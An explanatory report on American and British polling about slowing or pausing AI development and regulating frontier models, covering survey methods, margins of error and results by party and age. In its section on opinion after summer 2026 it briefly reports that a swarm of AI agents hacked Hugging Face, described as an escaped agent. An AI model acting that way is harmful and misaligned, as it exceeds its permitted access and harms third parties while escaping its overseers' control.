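# American and British polling on slowing AI development and regulating frontier models

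## What do these polls measure, and what would public permission mean?

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) development should slow down or pause, and whether governments should test and regulate the most capable systems. Most of these polls find majorities in favor of caution, though the size of the majority varies. The subject is now part of ordinary American politics. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that even leaders of the companies building the most powerful models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

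A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question, while older systems did a single job, such as recognizing faces. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. They train it in a data center, where it learns patterns from vast amounts of text and other data, then test it and release it, often as a chatbot like ChatGPT.

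Under a pause, companies would stop developing more powerful models, either for a set time or until they met a condition such as proof of safety, though people could go on using the models already on sale. Under a slowdown, development would continue at a reduced pace, for instance because a government required longer tests between one model and the next. Regulation need not affect the pace much. It might mean pre-release testing (safety checks that a model must pass before the public can use it), licenses for developers, outside audits or a duty to report accidents. Someone can favor strict testing and oppose a pause. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving "too fast" has not said which of these measures, if any, the government should take.

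### How a poll is made

A poll's results depend on who is in the sample. To build a probability panel, the pollster starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually of home addresses, picks names or addresses at random, and invites those people to take surveys regularly. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits its AmeriSpeak panel this way. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, typically through an online advertisement or a rewards site, and the pollster then tries to make the sample of volunteers resemble the population. Opt-in panels are faster and much cheaper.

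Most research on attitudes to AI has not used random samples. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, is the fullest guide to that research. It draws on a database of 189 public surveys from 2014 to 2023. Among the studies whose sampling method could be identified, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments. Nearly all of the 189 surveys came from academics, so the figures describe university research before 2024 better than they describe the press polls of 2026.

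Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but a tenth of the sample, each of them counts double. CBS News and the survey firm YouGov weighted their May 2026 AI poll by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. AP-NORC (2026), the polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, also uses the 2024 vote. But weighting corrects only for traits the pollster can measure. If the young people who answer surveys are more interested in technology than those who don't, doubling their weight increases the resulting bias.

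Pollsters also choose whether to represent all adults, only registered voters, or only the people they expect to vote. Fox News (2026) draws its respondents at random from a national list of registered voters, while Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) covers 1,004 voters in the "likely electorate." Likely-voter samples suit a campaign manager, but adult samples are a better fit for a question about public permission, since people who never vote will live with the consequences of AI as much as anyone. The choice may not change the totals much. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI is moving too quickly, close to what polls of all adults find for its development.

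Readers can check a poll's topline, which gives the exact wording of each question and the percentage for every answer. CBS News (2026) published one for its May poll. Headlines drawn from a topline can mislead even when their numbers are correct. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the opposite. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but the largest group, 43%, said the risks and benefits were about equal.

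A topline also shows whether respondents could decline to choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported February 2026 results in which 16% of adults answered "not sure." Dreksler and colleagues found a "don't know" option in only 11% of the questions in their database. Without that option, some people make up an answer on the spot (pollsters call this a non-attitude), and readers can't identify those answers from the percentages.

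### The margin of error, worked through

A poll of a random sample will miss the true figure by some amount, through luck alone. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the share giving an answer. Pollsters normally set *p* at 0.5, which produces the largest margin. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if a pollster drew many samples in the same way and put the margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true figure.

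*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from the AmeriSpeak panel on September 24–28, 2026. The stated margin of error is ±2.9 points, which is larger than the formula for a simple random sample of that size gives.

1.96 × √( 0.25 / 2,140 ) = 0.0212, or about ±2.1 points

The gap arises partly because NORC selects areas first and then households within them. Neighbors tend to resemble one another, so a second household on the same street adds less information than one in another state. Weighting also reduces precision, because some people's answers count more than others'. Statisticians express the combined loss as a design effect, the square of the ratio of the real margin of error to the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. Here that is (2.9 ÷ 2.12)², or about 1.9, so the 2,140 interviews provide about as much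 information as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

The poll's main result is that 64% of adults think AI is developing too quickly, or about 61% to 67% with the larger margin. The figures for Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) are less precise because each is based on fewer people. A group of 700 with the same design effect would have a margin of about ±5 percentage points.

Not every pollster makes this adjustment, though the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reports its design effect beside the margin of error. Bryson Gillette ran a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* gives the margin for a simple random sample, even though the firm weighted its data. An online poll of registered voters from Napolitan News Service (2026) also gives the simple-random margin.

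| Poll | Sample | Stated margin | Simple-random margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | 2,140 adults | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | 1.9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | ±3.5 | ±2.7 | 1.7 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 adults | ±2.7 | ±2.2 | 1.6 |
| Puck, July 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | ±3.6 | ±3.1 | 1.4 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | 1.0 |
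| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 |

The smallest margin in the table therefore belongs to a poll whose publisher left something out, and it does not indicate greater accuracy. A deeper problem arises when the respondents are volunteers, because the formula assumes random selection. Langer (2026), a pollster speaking at the annual conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted the association's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. Firms that use opt-in panels publish one anyway. No margin, on any kind of sample, covers errors from question wording or from people who never answer.

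### How far off are opt-in panels?

The most useful test is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In the summer of 2021, Pew put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each, three from probability panels and three opt-in, and compared the answers with 28 figures from government data on subjects like voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. The opt-in error was 11.2 points among adults under 30 and nearly as high among Hispanic adults.

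Pew blames much of this on "bogus respondents," who click through for the reward and mostly answer yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% or 2% in the probability panels. This is a particular problem for AI polling, because so many of its questions ask whether people support or agree with a proposal, and a careless yes counts as support. However, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because people who join survey panels are more likely to vote. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point.

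Many British polls on AI use YouGov's panel, where fraudulent respondents distorted a survey on churchgoing. That survey, for the Bible Society, showed monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rising from 8% of adults in 2018 to 12% in 2024, with the largest rise among the young. Surveys using random samples found no such rise. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* cites the British Social Attitudes survey, in which churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% of adults over the same years. In 2026, YouGov re-examined its data, found fraudulent respondents concentrated in the groups that the study emphasized, and apologized. It estimates that they changed the main result by "a few points" and says that under 1% of its British panelists now fail its checks. Fraud could also affect the AI polls, though it distorts figures for small and hard-to-reach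 groups more than national totals.

Specialists still disagree about how much to trust random selection, and several of them work for organizations that sell survey services. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, cite fraud rates of 15% to 30% as common in opt-in surveys and warn that AI agents can now pass attention checks almost every time. Both work for NORC, which sells access to its probability panel, AmeriSpeak. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample. They point out that only about 2% to 3% of people invited to the most rigorous probability surveys now respond, and that these people are unlikely to be typical of the rest. One probability survey that Enns ran before the 2020 election overstated Joe Biden's lead by more than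 16 points. Enns and Marshall also object that Pew's three opt-in samples used simple quotas and did not represent the best opt-in methods. Verasight's staff had earlier put Pew's questions to their own panel, and Enns, Goranson and colleagues reported smaller errors than in any of those three samples.

Enns and Marshall are probably right that a sample's label is no longer enough to tell how accurate it is. But their best evidence comes from elections, and Pew's comparison covers a much wider range of facts. Neither measures the error on a question about AI, because there is no official record of what people think about it. If the errors are of a similar size, they matter little when 64% say one thing and 8% the opposite, but a great deal when the two sides are ten points apart or when someone quotes the views of 18- to 29-year-olds from an opt-in poll.

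### Who commissions the polls

Non-partisan research bodies do much of the careful polling. In the United States, these include Pew and AP-NORC. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed the public jointly with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Universities also run surveys, including Annenberg's in the United States. Dreksler and colleagues cite an academic study that asked British adults how much weight AI should carry in government decisions. News organizations such as Fox News and CBS News commission polls to report on them, and the polling firms YouGov and Ipsos have published their own AI results in Britain.

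Most government polling on AI is British. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran a tracker survey on data and AI, and the Office for National Statistics asks about AI in a regular survey of adults in Great Britain. Dreksler and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no tracker in the United States that repeated the same AI questions over time, which is one reason to be careful with claims about American trends.

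The last group has a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute in the United States and ControlAI in Britain both want stronger rules for advanced AI, and both have commissioned polls from YouGov. Businesses that sell or advise on AI, such as the consultancy Deloitte, also publish surveys. Evidence that sponsors bend results comes mainly from medicine, where, as Dreksler and colleagues note, industry funding is associated with conclusions that favor industry. A sponsor can do this without falsifying anything, by picking the friendliest wording or leaving disappointing questions unpublished. An advocacy poll with a full topline is still usable evidence, and readers can check its wording, but a poll released only as a single percentage in a press release is much weaker evidence.

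### Social license

Some people who cite these polls go beyond the public's preferences and argue that AI developers lack its permission for what they are doing. In other industries, this kind of permission is known as a social license, or social license to operate. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) defines it as the extent to which local communities and other affected groups approve of a project, company or organization. It is informal, people can withdraw it, and a company can hold every legal permit and still not have it.

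The term "social licence" is usually credited to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. Mining companies had learned that a government permit did not guarantee a working mine if people living nearby objected. According to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, Cooney described two tracks of approval, one from the government and one from local communities and their allies, and warned that companies without the second could get stuck in legal challenges. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney finds it ironic that opponents of mines now treat as a principle what began as the industry's own way of managing risk.

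Vanclay shows that the phrase is older than that. An Australian banker used it in August 1996, and it also appears in a doctoral thesis on American colleges. Mining made the phrase famous, and an early mining example that Vanclay found shows what the idea is for. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, said that a company needed a social license, or broad community consent, and admitted that BHP had made a mistake at the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. It had talked to communities along the river but had not paid enough attention to the group living where the sediment was worst.

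It has never been clear how much approval is enough. Carnegie Council's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* describes companies resisting a stricter standard, community consent, because they fear giving a small group a veto. Seeking approval is harder for AI than for a mine, because a mining company can find and ask the people who live nearby. If the worst predictions about frontier models are right, everyone is at risk, and a national poll is one of the few ways to ask for their views.

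### Four things a poll might measure

Polls about AI record at least four kinds of attitude, and people often quote one as if it were another.

Some polls measure whether people like or use AI products. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 21% of American adults used AI every day in their personal lives in November 2025, up from 14% in April, and 38% never used it. But someone may use a chatbot because it is handy or an employer expects it, and still want the company behind it under much tighter control.

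A respondent who backs pre-release testing is saying what the government should do, which need not predict how that person will behave. Dreksler and colleagues warn that support for a use of AI does not show that someone intends to use it, and that opposition does not show how someone will vote.

People can trust a company and still want policies that check its work. In a British government survey of October 2023, which Dreksler and colleagues summarize, 42% of British adults and 48% of Americans trusted technology companies to make sure their AI was safe, while 76% and 73% wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. Some of the people who trusted the companies must therefore have wanted the tests as well.

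**Accepting a risk** comes closest to permission, since the dispute over frontier models is largely about dangers that developers may impose on people who never bought anything from them. A customer can accept a risk to herself by using a product, but not on behalf of her neighbor, just as buyers of copper could not accept a risk on behalf of the villages on the Ok Tedi.

Whether people accept the risk is also the hardest thing to measure. To answer properly, respondents need some idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, who would suffer it and what society would give up by avoiding it. Experts disagree about most of that. One person may think a catastrophe very unlikely and still refuse the risk because nobody asked for her consent. Another may think it fairly likely and accept it for the sake of new medicines. A question about how worried people are would wrongly suggest that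 the second person is less willing to accept the risk. Researchers who study public reactions to other technologies have not settled what "acceptance" means. Some count only what people think, while others include what they do. Dreksler and colleagues judge that existing polls do not yet give a solid understanding of how the public thinks about AI's risks and benefits.

Pollsters tend to ask for a comparison instead. In the Napolitan poll of March 2026, 43% of registered voters said that letting companies develop AI with limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% said that strict regulation was, because it might let a country like China take the lead. Another 23% were not sure. These answers only rank the two risks, so a voter in either camp might have found both acceptable, or neither.

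## How many Americans want AI development slowed or paused?

Journalists reporting these polls often merge three claims: that AI development is too fast, that it should slow down, and that it should stop. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), for instance, reports support for "slowing AI development" in a Politico poll whose respondents chose between pausing and continuing development. Support for these claims differs widely. In most polls from 2026, between 59% and 71% of Americans say AI is moving too fast. In a September poll offering four courses of action, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, but only 30% wanted them to stop. About two-thirds support a pause when pollsters ask only whether they support or oppose one.

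### Too fast

Polling on the pace of AI grew quickly in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model) for six months. By April, YouGov was testing different wordings of a question about a pause. In August, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) released a YouGov poll in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. On a more detailed version of the question, 72% again chose slowing and 15% chose speeding up. In the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard nonhuman minds, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast. ChatGPT was at most about a year old when these polls were taken, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

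Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI in 2026, but their questions differed slightly. In January, Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact percentages. In February, Pew asked adults whether AI was advancing too quickly. In early May, YouGov (2026) polled its opt-in panel for The Economist about the pace of development, then asked a similar question at the end of the month and again in July. In September, AP-NORC asked about how AI technology is developing in the United States.

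The table adds a column that none of these pollsters published. The column shows the share of respondents who said "too fast" among those who gave an opinion.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| RealClearPolling (Fox News, registered voters), January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
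| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27, 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC), September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The last column, which excludes unsure respondents, changes some of the apparent trends. Among people with an opinion, the share telling YouGov "too fast" was slightly higher in late May than three weeks earlier, although the raw figure fell six points. The early May poll apparently didn't let respondents say they were unsure, since its three answers add up to 100%, while about 12% chose that option in the later poll. The rise since 2023 also looks less certain. The raw figures show 49% in AIMS and 64% in AP-NORC, but most of that gap disappears when unsure respondents are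 excluded. A comparison with Pew would still show a rise of 15 points. None of these comparisons is reliable, because each organization worded the question differently.

Very few Americans want AI development to go faster. The share saying "too slow" is at most 8% in every poll, regardless of who ran it or how they recruited the sample.

One low outlier is an April 2026 poll by the British firm Public First, in which a 44% plurality said AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), which reproduces a Politico story. That is 15 points below the next-lowest figure from 2026, and YouGov reported 71% only weeks later. Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far and back, so the poll more likely offered different answer choices.

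People who say AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of different things, such as a lab training a new frontier model, a school handing out chatbots, or an employer replacing its call center workers with AI. Fox News asked about "use", which suggests schools and employers, while the other pollsters let respondents decide what is moving too fast.

### Slowing and stopping

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to separating support for a slowdown from support for a halt. The university, which sponsors its own polls, interviewed 1,202 adults on September 24–27 (margin of error ±3.5 points) and offered them four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% chose to slow down, and the remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave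 no answer. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, combined the first two groups into "nearly eight in 10" who favored slowing or stopping, though most of them chose slowing down.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published a week before Quinnipiac began interviewing, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

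More Americans support slowing AI development than say it is moving too fast, even though wanting a slowdown is the stronger position. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said "too fast," while 77% in Quinnipiac's poll, taken on almost the same days, favored slowing or stopping development. That 13-point gap is well beyond what the two margins of error would explain. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% thought development was too fast, but 69% supported a six-month pause and 71% supported government regulation that slows development.

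Sensible caution may explain part of the extra support. People who don't know whether the pace is right can still want companies to slow down until someone finds out, and 19% of AIMS respondents were unsure about the pace. Quinnipiac's option to stop also mentioned safety, a reason that AP-NORC's question didn't give. But some of the extra support comes from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. When AIMS asked whether people opposed, rather than supported, regulation that slows AI, 37% were opposed. If 71% really supported such regulation, at most 29% could have opposed it.

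Support for a pause depends heavily on what else is on offer.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | For a pause or stop | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or either of two other options | 30% | n/a |
| The Express Tribune (Public First for Politico), September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% | 31% |
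| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Common Dreams (Data for Progress), September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill with a pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. Its question paired a pause with the argument that AI is already "good enough," and the opposing option with the argument that more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause, and about a fifth chose neither.

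*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (Verasight, 2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults that Verasight paid for and ran from July 30 to August 4, 2025. Respondents read that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place, and 67% supported the idea. That is probably near the highest support a pause could get, because the question attributed the proposal to experts and gave no reason to reject it. Still, 36% supported it strongly and only 5% opposed it strongly, and the favorable wording seems unlikely to explain that whole gap.

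Respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute got much more information. They read a description of "superhuman AI" that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, then rated a series of benefits and risks. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have backed both, even though development cannot be slow and paused at once. Regulating AI the way governments regulate software, a much lighter approach, drew more support than the pause did. Respondents were approving whatever sounded responsible, and the ranking of the approaches is more informative than any single percentage.

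These polls could all be accurate, because a pause can be acceptable to two-thirds of the public and still be the first choice of under a third. In Quinnipiac's poll, people who would tolerate a halt could choose a slowdown instead, and many presumably did. Public First offered no such middle option and found support for a pause 18 points higher. The samples and wordings also differ, so the middle option may not account for the whole difference. Other pollsters have set policies against an objection or a drawback. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) did this for most of its policy questions in June 2026, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News question that set caution against staying ahead of countries like China.

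### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

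Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and released the results within a week. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The article doesn't say whether a campaign for the bill paid for the poll or the firm funded it itself. It matters more that the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

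Bryson Gillette's survey gives some idea of how much support the ban would get alone. Thirty percent of adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed. About a third would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe, and 16% would let it go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. So about as many people support a permanent ban as chose Quinnipiac's option to stop, and about twice as many support at least a conditional ban. In 2023, 63% of AIMS respondents favored banning smarter-than-human AI, but AIMS asked whether they supported a ban, without offering a conditional option.

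### Party, age and sex

Republicans are less worried about the pace than Democrats, though a majority of them still call it too fast. The size of the gap varies from poll to poll:

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast (YouGov, May 9–11) | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| Too fast (YouGov, May 29–June 1) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Too fast (YouGov, July 25–27) | 68% | 65% | 56% |
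| Too fast (Labow, AP-NORC, September) | 76% | n/a | 54% |
| Support the Sanders–Casar bill (Common Dreams, September) | 72% | 70% | 63% |

The bill had the support of 63% of Republicans, even though its two sponsors were from the left of Congress. In Public First's poll, which presented a pause against an argument for continuing, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose the pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. The bipartisan majority is therefore firmer for the view that AI is developing too fast than for a pause.

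Older Americans are more likely to say AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of those aged 65 and over said so, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Opt-in panels like YouGov's are less reliable for young adults, but Fox News found the same pattern in January.

Polls conflict on whether younger Americans are more optimistic about AI. In the same YouGov poll, adults under 30 were the most optimistic age group about AI's long-term effect on society. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Only 11% of the younger group expected a positive impact. Annenberg's sample includes just 213 people under 30, but the gap between the age groups is larger than sampling error would produce.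 The two polls asked somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the conflict. To the extent that the results still conflict, Annenberg's figure deserves more trust because it comes from a probability panel.

Young people may also be objecting to AI's effect on jobs rather than its speed. In the YouGov poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families rely on, even though a third thought AI was moving at about the right pace. When a Fox News poll question mentioned competition with other countries in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely to favor caution than those over 65.

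Women are warier of AI than men are. Fox News found them more likely to say that AI use is moving too quickly. In Bryson Gillette's survey, men made up 66% of the people who wanted superhuman AI developed without special conditions, and women made up 55% of those who wanted it never developed, or developed only after it was proven safe. A pause was among the three most popular approaches for women but not for men. It was also in the top three among people without a college degree and in households earning under $50,000 a year.

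### Extinction and misuse

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will wipe out humanity range from about a fifth to about three-quarters, but the pollsters asked about different things.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But people can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. When Public First asked about the size of the risk, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and 37% saw at least a significant one.

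Fewer people expect AI to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely. At nearly the same time, YouGov asked about a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. In response, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The claim is absolute, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in three could reasonably disagree with it.

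YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Four months later, Quinnipiac reported in its headline that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Events in between may have changed some minds, but both results could easily be true of a public in which most people take the possibility seriously and perhaps a quarter expect it.

When Bryson Gillette asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad reason, a result that is hard to take at face value. A few may have meant that extinction is too remote to guide policy. Others probably misread the confusing scale and took "bad" to describe extinction itself, and some may have answered without reading the question. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason, compared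 with 48% of low scorers. Confusion among low scorers could explain that gap, but so could high scorers' greater knowledge of AI.

About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look powerful.

More Americans worry about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion. CBS News found in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so the 52% includes many who fear both.

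This makes it harder to read these fears as support for a pause. Criminals could keep misusing current models during a pause, so someone who worries mainly about misuse might reasonably prefer limits on who can use AI and for what. But more powerful models could make misuse worse, which would be a reason to pause, and Quinnipiac's question doesn't show which way respondents reasoned.

### Did opinion move after the summer of 2026?

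In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Further security breaches then became public. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and the chief executives of both companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. If events can change public opinion on AI, these should have.

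To show whether opinion changed, a pollster has to repeat a question in the same form. Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September come from different questions, so comparing them can't show a trend. The comparison would suggest no change if everyone is counted, but a ten-point fall, from 75% to 65%, if people who gave no opinion are excluded.

YouGov's series on pace is better, though its last poll came too early for most of these events. The share saying "too quickly" went from 65% at the start of June to 63% in late July. The July poll had a margin of error of ±3.3 points, and the earlier one was about the same size, so the margin on the change between them is

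√( 3.3² + 3.3² ) = 4.7 points

A two-point drop is well within the margin of error. The share among Republicans fell further, from 66% to 56%. Republicans make up about a third of the sample, so the margin of error on their change is roughly 8 points, and the drop slightly exceeds it. With three party groups, chance alone would push at least one of them past its margin about 14% of the time. The drop might also be real, since President Trump has argued against slowing down and partisans often follow their leaders. Another poll with the same question would help settle whether it is.

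Quinnipiac's polls, which span the whole summer, ask whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm than good in March, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September, after the hack, the resignation and the executives' warnings, the figure was 53%. Opinion had therefore worsened before the summer and then barely changed. But an escaped AI agent may have little effect on how people judge AI in their daily lives, and answers to a question about survival or pausing might have shifted more.

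Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The two surveys were nearly two years apart, so much of the rise could have come before March 2026, while Quinnipiac's figure was also climbing.

Opinion on data centers did change during 2026. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to one in their community in March and 72% in September. Annenberg's figures are stronger evidence of a change, because 1,241 of the 1,320 people in its summer survey had also answered in February or March. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and by about the same amount among the people who answered both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative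 impact on the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%. Annenberg finished interviewing on July 19, weeks before the resignations and warnings of September. Claims Journal links the backlash against data centers to electricity prices.

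## Which rules for frontier models do Americans support?

More Americans support rules for frontier models than support a pause. In most recent polls, 70% to 90% favor safety tests before release, outside review or published test results, and Republicans favor them nearly as often as Democrats.

Most of these measures would make a voluntary practice legally mandatory. According to the question wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a federal office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test the most advanced models of several large companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal. Companies can refuse voluntary tests, and pollsters ask whether they should still be allowed to.

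### The general demand for rules

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said too little. When the center asked all respondents again in June and July, 68% said too little, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance.

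In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of respondents said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI. The only answers offered were "enough" and "not enough," so its figure may be higher partly because respondents couldn't choose "about right."

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Ninety-seven percent of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But only 54% wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to agree on a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own (respondents could choose more than one). The 97% can include people who would leave the rules entirely to industry, so it doesn't measure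 support for legislation.

### Testing before release

A testing law would make a developer check a finished model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, before the public could use it. A weak version requires only that the company run the tests. A stronger one requires the model to meet a set standard, or the company to prove that the model is safe. Proving safety is much harder, because tests can reveal some dangers but can't rule out all of them.

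Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, polled on both of the stronger versions. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 76% of adults thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, while 12% disagreed and 12% were unsure. Two months later, the group gave 2,257 likely voters a choice in *National AI Toplines* (2025). Eighty-six percent said developers of advanced AI should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, and 7% said developers should decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough. Few people want a company to judge the safety of its own product, so offering that alternative probably increased the majority. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents an argument for and an argument against a testing bill, and found 71% in favor.

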